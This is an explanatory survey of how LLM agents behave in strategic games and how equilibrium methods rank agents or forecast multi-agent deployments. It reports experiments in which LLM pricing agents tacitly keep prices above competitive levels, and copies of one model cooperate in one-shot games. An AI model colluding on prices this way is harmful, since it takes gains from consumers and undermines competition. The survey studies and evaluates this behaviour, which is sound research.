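| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.91 | 79% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 2.29 | 72% |
| DeepSeek Flash | 1.51 | 24% |
| GPT-5 nano | 2.62 | −15% |

GPT-5 nano's firms earned less than in the Nash equilibrium because their prices drifted so high that customers stopped buying. Half of the DeepSeek markets ended near the Nash equilibrium, and the rest had higher prices.

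Even the profitable high prices were probably not an equilibrium of the repeated game. A firm that cut its price to 1.50 while its rivals stayed at 2.05 would raise its profit per round from 0.20 to 0.34. The high price is an equilibrium only if each firm expects its rivals to respond strongly enough to make such a cut unprofitable. But after round 30, when a rival undercut them, Claude agents lowered their prices in the next round only 18% of the time, and Gemini agents only 22%. These figures include undercuts of a single cent, so a larger cut might have provoked a stronger response.

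In four of the 20 Gemini markets, the price stayed at 3.00, which every Gemini agent had chosen in the first round. Each firm earned less than half of its Nash profit, yet the agents described the situation as a stable cooperative equilibrium. The folk theorem allows even this obvious mistake if the firms are patient enough and expect rivals to answer any price cut by selling at cost, so it can do little to narrow a forecast.

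Results also changed when different models competed. With one firm per model, the average price was 1.41, close to the Nash equilibrium. But markets with two Gemini and two Claude firms captured 92% of the possible gain, more than either model achieved alone. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) uses a theoretical model to predict that high prices are harder to sustain when some agents are less patient than others, because impatient agents have more to gain from undercutting.

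Bichler and colleagues show that the same kind of agent can behave differently depending on what it sees and how it sets prices. In their main game, firms sell identical products and the cheapest firm gets all the customers, so the Nash price is close to cost. Most standard learning algorithms reach roughly that price. Agents that saw the full history of both firms' prices and set a new price every round kept prices high, leaving consumers 15% of the gains from trade. Agents that saw only summaries of their own results, and chose a probability distribution over prices every 25 or 50 rounds, moved close to the Nash equilibrium and left consumers 95% of the gains.

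To find out which difference mattered, Bichler and colleagues changed one feature at a time in a market with differentiated products and ran each design five times. Hiding the rival's price or summarising the history roughly halved the gap between the agents' prices and the Nash equilibrium price. Asking for a probability distribution instead of a single price made little difference. The folk theorem assumes that players can observe one another's actions, so it makes sense that hiding prices weakened cooperation.

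More firms did not always mean lower prices. In single runs with Gemini 3 Flash agents that saw every price, the price in a market of three firms repeatedly fell towards the Nash price and rose again, while a market of four settled at the highest price allowed. Bichler and colleagues do not claim that any of these patterns is an equilibrium, because they did not test whether an agent could have earned more with a different strategy.

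### Contributing with nothing to gain

Repeated play cannot explain all cooperation. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in a game with six players, each of whom starts with 40 units. In each of ten rounds, a player puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool. If the pool reaches 120 units, everyone keeps what they have left. Otherwise, a catastrophe destroys everyone's remaining units with probability p.

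If players maximize expected payoffs, everyone contributing nothing is an equilibrium at every level of risk. If p is at least ½, there are also equilibria in which the pool reaches exactly 120, such as everyone contributing a fair share of 20. If p is below ½, contributing nothing is the only equilibrium outcome.

The basic prompt said that the group "must" reach the target and did not specify each player's goal. Another version used neutral wording and told players that only their own final cash payoff mattered. The table gives the average contribution when six copies of the same model played together, with ten games per condition.

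| Model | p = 0, basic prompt | p = 0, goal stated | p = 0.1, goal stated | p = 0.9, goal stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |
| Equilibrium | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 or 20 |

With p = 0.1, a player who strongly dislikes risk might reasonably contribute to avoid a small chance of losing everything. With p = 0, that risk is gone, and the other players cannot affect a player's payoff, so they cannot reward cooperation or punish its absence. Therefore, no equilibrium of the repeated game can include a contribution, yet four of the five models contributed with the basic prompt.

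Unclear instructions mostly explain this for Claude and Gemini, which contributed almost nothing once they were told that only their own payoff mattered. Just removing words such as "must" and "disaster" had little effect on them. Even with the goal stated, only GPT-5.6 Luna went from contributing little at low risk to contributing a fair share at high risk.

Ignorance of the payoffs does not fully explain this. When asked separately, the Claude, Gemini and GPT models mostly identified which of two strategies would earn more on average at each level of risk, but with the basic prompt their contributions hardly changed as the risk changed. Huynh and colleagues suggest that training may have taught models to contribute their share unless told otherwise, or that they treat an equal split as the obvious choice. Their data cannot distinguish between these explanations. Grok's agents also kept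 contributing after the pool had reached its target, possibly because they had to add up the contributions themselves and made mistakes.

Huynh and colleagues also placed one agent among five simple programs that followed fixed rules, such as always contributing 4. The agent played the exact best response in only 186 of 1,000 games, and in all of those the best response was the fair share. When the best response was to contribute nothing, none of the models did so throughout the game, although the strategy was simple enough for them to carry out.

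People playing a similar game responded more to risk. In the original experiment, human groups reached the target in half of the games when the risk was 90% and in none when it was 10%.

### Cooperation in a single round

Agents sometimes cooperate even in games played only once. In Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues' *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026), two copies of a model each chose once from a payoff table, without communicating. Each copy was told in its prompt that it should maximise its own reward and that its counterpart was running the same model. A score of 0 meant the same total payoff as the worst symmetric Nash equilibrium, and 1 meant the best possible total.

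Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna scored above 0 in nearly all kinds of two-player game. Some of these games have several Nash equilibria, so agents can earn more than they would in one equilibrium by playing another. In one example, both copies chose option A, which is a Nash equilibrium, and earned 3 and 2. In the mixed equilibrium, they would have earned 1.2 each on average.

In the prisoner's dilemma, however, a score above 0 requires at least one player to choose an action that earns less whatever the other player does. GPT-5.6 Luna scored about 0.5 to 0.6, and most of the 13 models scored between 0.2 and 0.65. One possible reason is that each copy predicts that the other will reason the same way and so make the same choice. This possibility matters when deciding whether to count copies of one model as separate players.

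Cooperation was much less reliable in larger groups. Sinishaw and colleagues tested 11 smaller open-weight models in games between two teams, with four to six agents in total. When each agent had three actions, most models scored below the equilibrium in nearly every kind of game. The researchers did not test Gemini or GPT in teams because of the cost, so the results do not show whether leading models have the same difficulty.

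### Several agents with private information

In *Engineering Simplicity*, Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026) tested agents with private information by running auctions with three bidders. Each bidder knew only its own value for the item, a random whole number of dollars from 0 to 49. The highest bidder won and paid the second-highest bid. Bidding one's true value is the best strategy whatever the others do, so everyone bidding truthfully is a Nash equilibrium.

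All four models bid too little on average, by $0.50 for Claude 3.5 Haiku, $1.60 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, $3.30 for GPT-4o and $5.30 for Gemma 3 27B. Small errors like these lose little money. If the others bid truthfully, a bidder with a value of $30 who bids $3.30 too little loses about 12 cents per auction on average, out of an expected profit of about $3.60. But some bids were $10 or $20 away from the bidder's value, and the expected loss grows roughly with the square of the error.

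Presentation made a large difference here too. When the price rose step by step and each bidder only had to decide whether to stay in, the average error fell to between $0.10 and $1.20, even though the allocation and payment rule were the same. In the original format, setting out the possible outcomes roughly halved the errors. Models don't need to be told to bid truthfully if the format makes it obvious that they should. Zhu and colleagues chose old models because these still made enough mistakes to study. Stronger models that already bid almost truthfully have little to gain from a simpler format.

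Tests in richer games usually compare models with one another, not with an equilibrium. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) had leading models from February 2026 play about 31,000 games of Werewolf, in which two of the eight players are secretly werewolves and the others try to identify them through discussion and voting. The scores estimate each model's skill in each role, but not how much a player could gain by changing strategy, so they cannot show how close play was to a Nash equilibrium.

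Their poker tournament also doesn't test multiplayer equilibrium, because each of its 900,000 hands had only two players. The models were prompted to play a theoretically optimal strategy by default and depart from it only to exploit an opponent. Smaller poker tests can be misleading. In *Implicit Strategic Optimization* (2026), each model played 100 hands against Slumbot, a program that plays close to equilibrium. The tiny Qwen3-1.7B won 2.8 big blinds per hand, while GPT-5 won 0.1. Pluribus won only about 0.05 per hand against professionals, so luck must explain most of the difference.

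*SpinGPT* (2025) reported that even leading models could not play poker competently from a prompt alone, but models have improved a lot since then. Negotiation experiments such as Anthropic's office market are closer to real deployments, but nobody knows the equilibria of those markets, so researchers cannot compare the agents' behaviour with an equilibrium prediction.

### Models of imperfect players

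Behavioural economists have developed alternatives to Nash equilibrium for people, who also depart from it. One is quantal response, in which players choose better actions more often but sometimes make mistakes, especially when mistakes are cheap. In the usual version, a player chooses action a with probability proportional to

e^(u(a)/λ),

where u(a) is the action's expected payoff and a larger λ means more frequent mistakes. In a quantal response equilibrium, everyone's expectations also take the others' mistakes into account. In the three-agent market-entry game, the symmetric Nash equilibrium has each agent entering 29% of the time. The corresponding figure is 32% with λ = 0.1 and 38% with λ = 0.5.

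Level-k models instead limit how many steps players reason about each other. A level-0 player chooses at random, a level-1 player responds as if everyone else were level 0, a level-2 player responds as if everyone else were level 1, and so on. In the market-entry game, a level-1 agent stays out because two random opponents would probably leave no room for it. A level-2 agent expects the others to stay out, so it enters. If all three agents are level 2, they all enter and lose money.

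James Wright and Kevin Leyton-Brown compared these approaches in 2010, using published data on people playing unfamiliar games. Nash equilibrium predicted people's choices poorly. The best predictions came from quantal level-k, a model in which people reason through a limited number of steps and make mistakes less often when those mistakes would lower their payoff more.

Models fitted to people may not transfer to AI agents. People tend to bid too much in the kind of auction Zhu and colleagues studied, but the language models bid too little. Quantal response and level-k models also can't explain how Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite played Huynh and colleagues' game. When p = 0, contributing nothing always earns the most, so a quantal response player would choose it more often than any other contribution, at any λ. A level-k player would either contribute nothing or choose at random. The Gemini agents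 given the basic prompt contributed 2 in almost every round.

Another approach keeps the assumption that agents best-respond but changes their payoffs. Yao and colleagues assume that an agent cares about the other players' payoffs and about matching their actions, and they infer the weight it gives each from its choices. In their Cournot game, the weight on the other firm's payoff rises from 0 to 1 as the firms start to cooperate and returns to 0 in the last round. But they adjust the weights each round to match what the agents did, so the good fit is not evidence that the model would predict behavior in a new game. Hao and colleagues describe agents that choose among ways of reasoning, and the resulting equilibrium can differ from a Nash equilibrium of the original game.

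Bichler and colleagues tested a behavioural model of the agents that saw summaries of their own results, using games they had not used to fit it. In the model, an agent keeps much of its previous strategy, shifts towards prices that were recently profitable and rarely tries prices above its current range. When they replaced an agent with the model against the same opponents, the model's final average price differed from the agent's by 0.020 on average, where the highest price was 0.36. The other rules they tried, including a form of fictitious play, were off by 0.033 to 0.074. The model does not describe the agents that saw the full price history and kept prices high, so even a successful behavioural model may have to be replaced when a developer changes what an agent can see.

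## Can equilibrium-based evaluation of a multi-agent deployment be trusted?

Anyone deploying agents can first have them play one another many times. Researchers use the results of such matches to build a game and compute its equilibrium, either to rank the agents or to forecast what a population of them will do.

A ranking can be useful even if no agent ever plays the equilibrium, because it uses the equilibrium only to decide how much each match should count. But a forecast that the agents will play the equilibrium is wrong if they do something else.

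### Ranking agents in two-player games

The usual way to rank competitors is the Elo system from chess, which gives each competitor a single rating and predicts the winner from the difference between two ratings. These ratings cannot represent a cycle, such as the one among three Go programs in *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018). One version of AlphaGo beat another in 70% of games, the second version beat a program called Zen every time, and Zen beat the first version in 60% of games. Elo ratings predicted the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings. A developer can also raise an agent's Elo rating by entering many copies of an opponent it beats.

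Their alternative, Nash averaging, is based on a hypothetical game between two managers. Each picks an agent to enter, possibly at random, and a manager's payoff is the logarithm of the odds that their agent wins. This is a two-player zero-sum game, so linear programming can solve it. If there are several equilibria, the method uses the one that spreads probability most evenly across agents (maximum entropy). An agent's rating is its expected payoff against an opponent drawn from that equilibrium.

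Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each in 99% of matches. The equilibrium gives each agent a probability of one third, and all three have a rating of 0. Then someone adds a second copy of C. In a plain average over opponents, B rises to the top because it has gained an opponent it can beat, and A falls to the bottom. In the equilibrium, the two copies of C share C's original third, and all four agents have a rating of 0.

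The same method can rank agents by their scores on a set of tasks. One manager chooses an agent, and the other chooses a task to make it fail. Balduzzi and colleagues re-analysed 20 agents on 54 Atari games this way and found that the human player tied with the best programs. They concluded that the programs had looked better than human only because the collection contained too many games that suited the programs.

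*Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) objects that an equilibrium-based ranking may depend on only a few tasks, however many are available. It also objects that, because the ranking ignores copies of a task, it leaves no way to give an important task extra weight. For example, a company whose agents mostly answer billing questions would want those questions to count for more.

Small changes in the data can also change the result abruptly, as Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose agent 1 beats agent 2 in 82% of matches, agent 2 beats agent 3 in 82%, and agents 1 and 3 are almost evenly matched. If agent 3 wins 50.1% of its matches against agent 1, the three form a cycle and all are rated 0. If agent 1 wins 50.1% instead, there is no cycle, the equilibrium is to always pick agent 1, and agent 2's rating drops to −1.5. It would take hundreds of thousands of matches to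 tell these two cases apart.

### Ranking agents in larger games

Nash averaging works only for two-player zero-sum games. In other games, an equilibrium can be hard to compute, and different equilibria may rank the agents differently.

*α-Rank* (Omidshafiei, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2019) replaced Nash equilibrium with a simple evolutionary process. Each player has a population whose members all use the same strategy. Now and then, a mutant with a different strategy appears in one of the populations. It either dies out or takes over, and it is more likely to take over if its strategy gets a higher payoff against the other populations' strategies. The parameter α controls how strongly survival depends on payoffs. When α is large, the process almost never moves to a worse strategy. The method ranks outcomes by the share of time the process spends on them in the long run.

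In the three-agent market-entry game, α-Rank's process spends a third of its time on each of the three outcomes in which exactly one agent enters. In Jordan's game, where fictitious play cycles through six of the eight outcomes forever, α-Rank gives each of those six a weight of one sixth and the other two almost nothing. In this second game, α-Rank describes learning agents better than the Nash equilibrium does.

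Copies can distort the ranking, though. In the single-population version with the cycle of A, B and C, the process spends a third of its time on each agent when there are no copies. With a second copy of C, mutants that can displace A appear twice as often, so A's share falls to 20%. B's share rises to 40%, each copy of C gets 20%, and B ranks first.

Omidshafiei and colleagues say that α-Rank runs in polynomial time, but they mean polynomial in the number of profiles, where a profile is one choice of strategy for every player. Yang, Tutunov and colleagues (2019) point out in *α^α-Rank* that N players with k strategies each have kᴺ profiles, so the work grows exponentially with the number of players. With 25 players and two strategies each, there are about 33 million profiles.

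Match results are also noisy. In *Multiagent Evaluation under Incomplete Information*, Rowland, Omidshafiei and colleagues (2019) calculate how many matches are enough to get the ranking exactly right when α is very large. Suppose two players each choose among ten agents, payoffs run from −1 to 1, and switching agents always changes a player's expected payoff by at least 0.1. Their formula gives about 7,200 matches per profile for 95% confidence. If the smallest change is 0.01, it gives about 720,000.

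*Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces a way to rank strategies that works for any number of players and does not change when copies of a strategy are added. It uses a coarse correlated equilibrium, in which no player can gain on average by committing to one strategy instead of following recommendations. A strategy's rating is the average gain from committing to it, so no rating is above zero.

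Most games have many such equilibria, and the method selects one that players have the most to lose by leaving. It minimizes the largest gain from leaving, fixes the ratings that prevent that gain from going lower, and repeats this for the remaining strategies. Each step is a linear program, and every game has exactly one set of ratings. But the programs have an unknown for every profile, so they too become enormous when there are many players.

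In the market-entry game, this procedure selects the arrangement in which exactly one agent enters each time and each agent enters a third of the time. An agent that follows the arrangement earns 1/3 on average. Always staying out would earn 0, so its rating is −1/3. Always entering would earn −1/3, so its rating is −2/3.

| | Nash averaging | α-Rank | Deviation ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis | The most evenly spread Nash equilibrium | Long-run behaviour of an evolutionary process | The coarse correlated equilibrium that is costliest to leave |
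| Games | Two-player zero-sum | Any | Any |
| Effect of copies | None | Can change the ranking | None |

Marris and colleagues applied deviation ratings to language models from 2024, using their scores on the 18 tasks of the LiveBench benchmark. In their game, two players each choose a model, and a third chooses the task and earns more the further apart the two models' scores are. GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 405B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first place because each was particularly good at different tasks. Ranking them by average score would have made their order depend on which tasks the benchmark happened to contain.

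They also simulated a development process that repeatedly replaces the lowest-rated quarter of a small population of strategies with random new ones. Both deviation ratings and plain averages brought the population closer to equilibrium in a zero-sum game, but only deviation ratings did so in a general-sum game.

### Building a game from simulations

A tie for first place on a benchmark is no evidence of how agents running on those four models would behave together in a market. An analyst can forecast their behavior with empirical game-theoretic analysis, which estimates the payoff table from simulations. *Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald, 2024) surveys two decades of this work, much of it on auctions and markets.

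1. Choose a few policies. A policy is a complete strategy in the form of a program that can run.
2. Simulate profiles of these policies many times.
3. Average the results to estimate each policy's payoff in each profile.
4. Compute an equilibrium of the estimated game.
5. Look for a policy that would do better against this equilibrium, add it, and repeat.

*Analyzing Incentives for Protocol Compliance in Complex Domains* (2013), for example, applies this cycle to a routing protocol, starting with the most obvious strategies and adding others based on intermediate results.

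Wellman and colleagues illustrate the method with three bidders in a series of three auctions. Each bidder offers 30%, 50% or 70% of what the next item would add to the value of the items it has already won. If all three offer 30%, each earns 51.5 on average. A bidder that switched to 50% would earn 44.2, and one that switched to 70% would earn 28.9, so all three offering 30% is an equilibrium of the estimated game. With five bidders, all offering 30% is not an equilibrium, because each earns 37.6 but one that switched to 50% would earn 39.2. A forecast for a market of three can therefore fail when two more agents of the same kind join.

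Filling in the payoff table can take a lot of work. Suppose ten interchangeable agents each choose among five policies. Only the number of agents using each policy matters, so the table needs 1,001 profiles. If the agents are distinct, perhaps because their owners have different aims, it needs 5¹⁰, or 9,765,625.

Each profile needs many runs. If payoffs are between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality says that an average over m independent runs is off by more than ε with probability at most

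2e^(−2mε²).

For an error of at most 0.05 with 95% confidence, m must be at least ln(40)/(2 × 0.05²), or 738. That requires about 739,000 runs for the interchangeable agents and 7.2 billion for the distinct ones. If each run cost ten cents in computing, the first table would cost about $74,000 and the second about $720 million.

The 95% confidence applies to each payoff separately, and the smaller table contains 3,575 payoffs. Estimating all of them to within 0.05 simultaneously, with 95% confidence, takes 2,375 runs per profile, or 2.4 million in total. Even then, an exact equilibrium of the estimated game may be only a 0.1-Nash equilibrium of the simulated one, because the payoffs from switching and from not switching can each be off by 0.05. Reducing that 0.1 to 0.01 would take a hundred times as many runs.

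With too few runs, chance errors produce apparent equilibria that the simulated game does not have. Wellman and colleagues found many such false equilibria in 100 random auction games after 100 runs per strategy profile, and further runs steadily removed them.

Hoeffding's inequality covers the case where payoffs vary as much as possible, so an analyst can often use fewer simulations than it calls for. In a supply-chain trading competition, where one simulation took seven hours of processor time, much of the noise came from customer demand. Adjusting the results for demand cut the number of simulations needed by up to half.

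An analyst can also reduce the number of simulations by grouping agents into blocks. With ten agents, the analyst could vary one agent's policy while treating the other nine as three blocks of three, which leaves 175 profiles to simulate instead of 1,001. Brinkman used this kind of reduction in 2018 to study financial markets with up to 216 agents. The resulting errors were small, but in the worst case the method can produce arbitrarily large ones.

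### Training new policies

The last step of the procedure, finding a better policy, used to depend on an expert's ideas. Policy-space response oracles, which DeepMind researchers introduced in 2017, automate this step. The method uses reinforcement learning to train a policy that does as well as possible against the current equilibrium, then adds that policy to the game.

Suppose the procedure starts with one rock-paper-scissors policy, which always plays rock. Training against it produces a policy that always plays paper. In the equilibrium between these two policies, everyone plays paper, so the next round of training produces one that always plays scissors. With all three policies, the equilibrium is to choose each a third of the time. No policy can beat this on average, so the procedure stops.

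In a realistic market, the procedure might also stop because training failed to find a better policy, even though one exists. Each added policy also requires more computation. With ten interchangeable agents, adding a sixth policy raises the number of profiles in the game from 1,001 to 3,003. With more than two players, the analyst must also choose which equilibrium to train against.

### Checking a forecast

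An analyst who already has a forecast can test it without filling in the whole payoff table. Suppose the forecast names one policy for each of ten distinct agents, and each agent has four other policies. The analyst then needs to simulate only the forecast and the 40 profiles in which a single agent switches. At 738 runs per profile, this takes about 30,000 runs instead of 7.2 billion.

If the forecast is mixed, the analyst can draw the other agents' policies from it in each run. Fifty batches of runs, one for each combination of agent and policy, are then enough to estimate what each agent would earn from each policy.

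However, the test covers only the policies that the analyst tries. Let S be all the policies available to agent i, and T the ones tried. If σ is the forecast, then

max over s in T of uᵢ(s, σ₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(σ) ≤ max over s in S of uᵢ(s, σ₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(σ).

The left side is the largest gain the analyst can find, and the right side is the agent's true incentive to deviate. Apart from sampling error, the test therefore gives only a lower bound on that incentive.

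The bound can be badly misleading. In the three-agent market, each agent has a private cost between 0 and 1. An analyst might consider only two policies, always entering and never entering. If each agent enters with probability 0.134 whatever its cost, both policies earn 0 on average, so the measured gain from switching is 0 and this looks like an exact equilibrium. But entering is worth 0.5 minus the agent's cost, so an agent that entered only when its cost was below 0.5 would gain an average of 0.125 per round. The analyst missed this gain by not testing a policy that depends on the cost.

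A large measured gain from switching policies is good evidence that a forecast is not an equilibrium, but the agents may still behave as forecast because they may never discover the better policy or may not use it.

### Wrong payoffs and model updates

More runs do not help if the simulator rewards the agents for the wrong things. If its payoffs are off by up to 0.1, an exact equilibrium of the simulated game may be only a 0.2-Nash equilibrium of the real one, meaning an agent could gain up to 0.2 by changing its strategy. Such errors are likely when agents know little about what their owners want, as in Anthropic's book market.

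Even an accurate simulator's results go out of date when developers update the models. If a developer replaces the model behind one of the five policies, the analyst has to simulate again the 715 of the 1,001 profiles that include that policy. If all five policies run on the same model, replacing it makes the whole table out of date.

This makes forecasting harder than explaining what has already happened. After the 2003 supply-chain competition, when the programs could no longer change, an empirical game helped researchers understand why those programs had been prone to ruinous price cutting.

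### When many agents share one model

An analyst can also be wrong about who the players are. If ten agents run on models from two developers, the real game may be between the developers. *Who Is Really Playing?* (Shaki, Hartman and colleagues, 2026) studies this possibility with a mathematical model in which a few providers each advise a large population of clients. The clients follow the advice, and each provider tries to get the best total result for its own clients.

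Suppose one provider advises 90% of clients and another advises 10%, and clients meet at random in a prisoner's dilemma. If both clients cooperate, each loses 2, and if both defect, each loses 4. If only one cooperates, that client loses 5 and the other loses nothing. Clients who decided separately would all defect and lose 4 each.

With the two providers as players, the only equilibrium is for the large provider to tell its clients to cooperate and the small one to tell its clients to defect. The large provider's clients lose only 2.3 on average because they mostly meet one another. The small provider's clients lose 0.4 because they exploit the large provider's clients by defecting. Both clients cooperate in 81% of meetings in this equilibrium, whereas a forecast that treated every client as a player would predict no cooperation.

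Shaki and colleagues prove that if each provider advises clients in only one role, such as only buyers or only sellers, the possible outcomes are exactly the Nash equilibria of the original game, even though clients share a model. When providers advise several roles, the effect of their size depends on the game. A large provider's clients do worse than a small one's in the prisoner's dilemma, but better in a game where everyone wants to side with the majority.

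If the providers interact repeatedly, a version of the folk theorem applies, so almost any outcome can be an approximate equilibrium. This version is harder to prove than the usual one because a provider can see what its clients' opponents did but not who advised them. In the proof, the providers secretly change their advice at random times to help them work out who has broken an agreement.

Shaki and colleagues do not claim that this describes current deployments. A developer whose agents each work only for their own owner is not a single player in this sense, even if all the agents run on the same model. Copies of a model have cooperated in one-round games, which suggests that these agents' choices may still be correlated. Online advertising is closer to the theory, because a few platforms bid for many advertisers, sometimes for several in the same auction.

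The number of players also affects how much computation the analysis takes. If two developers each control five of the ten agents and must use one policy for all five, there are only 25 profiles. If they can give their agents different policies, each developer has 126 possible combinations of policies, which makes 15,876 profiles.

### A proposal to govern with equilibria

Wang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Active Alignment*, propose using Nash equilibria both to predict and to steer populations of language-model agents. Finding an equilibrium over everything an agent could write would be infeasible, so each agent instead chooses only how much weight to give the views of several groups of people. A language model trained on a group's answers represents that group, and the agent's answers are a weighted mixture of these models' answers.

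Their main example is a social network on which agents compete for attention. If wₘ is agent m's list of weights, its payoff is

β₁ aᵀwₘ − β₂ wₘᵀCwₘ − β₃ Σⱼ wₘᵀwⱼ,

where the sum covers all the other agents. The first term rewards an agent for appealing to large groups, whose sizes are in a. The second penalises it for mixing groups whose answers conflict, as measured by C, and the third penalises it for resembling other agents. The platform's rules determine the strengths β₁, β₂ and β₃.

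These payoffs give a simple formula for an equilibrium in which every agent gives some weight to every group. Wang and colleagues use it to look for "political exclusion", which they define as a group receiving less than 5% of the agents' weight. Exclusion occurs over wide ranges of the three strengths. In one example, a stronger reward for being different largely removes it, so a platform could try increasing that reward.

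The proposal is much weaker as a forecast, because Wang and colleagues assume the payoffs instead of inferring them from what agents do. They calculate equilibria for different strengths but don't compare them with the behaviour of agents that compete for attention. For instance, they report that exclusion occurs in 5.0% of the relevant settings for a small reasoning model and 1.1% for a similar model without reasoning. They calculated these figures by putting the models' answers into the formula, without observing whom the models chose to appeal to.

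The formula also leaves out other equilibria. With two agents and two groups of equal size, for example, both agents split their weight equally between the groups under the formula. In another equilibrium, one agent serves only the first group and the other serves only the second. Both agents get higher payoffs this way because they no longer resemble each other. Wang and colleagues focus on equilibria in which every weight is positive because, they argue, a zero weight makes exclusion inevitable. But in this example, each group has an agent devoted entirely to it.

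Wang and colleagues leave model updates and changes in user populations to future work. A platform could test the proposal by running agents under two reward schemes and checking whether their attention shifts between groups as the formula predicts.

### Running the deployment itself

A developer can also simulate the planned deployment directly, without computing an equilibrium. Wellman and colleagues consider simulation alone too flexible, because an analyst can produce a very wide range of outcomes by choosing what behaviour to assume. This objection is strongest when the simulated agents stand for people. But a developer can run the same programs it will deploy, so it doesn't have to guess how they behave.

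Direct simulation can reveal effects that a calculation from the owners' preferences would leave out, such as the advantage of stronger models in Anthropic's office market. It also takes little compute, because the developer needs to simulate only one profile.

Simulation results apply only to the agents and conditions simulated, and a developer rarely has its competitors' agents or their next versions. Rare events are also hard to rule out. After 299 runs without a collapse in prices, a developer can be 95% confident that the chance of one is below 1% per run. To show with the same confidence that it is below one in 10,000, the developer would need about 30,000 such runs.

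In a stress test, the developer changes the conditions to look for failures. Several of the pricing and cooperation experiments effectively did this, for example by replacing some firms' agents with best-response programs or by telling players that only their own payoff mattered. Patterns that had looked stable depended on the opponents or the instructions. But these tests used small artificial games and did not check a forecast against a real deployment.

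A stress test can also measure the incentive to deviate. A developer could train a new agent to earn as much as possible against the planned population, as policy-space response oracles do. If the new agent replaces an existing one, its extra earnings are a lower bound on what that agent's owner could gain by switching, and the other agents' losses show which of them the switch would harm. Both figures are useful whether or not the population is at an equilibrium.
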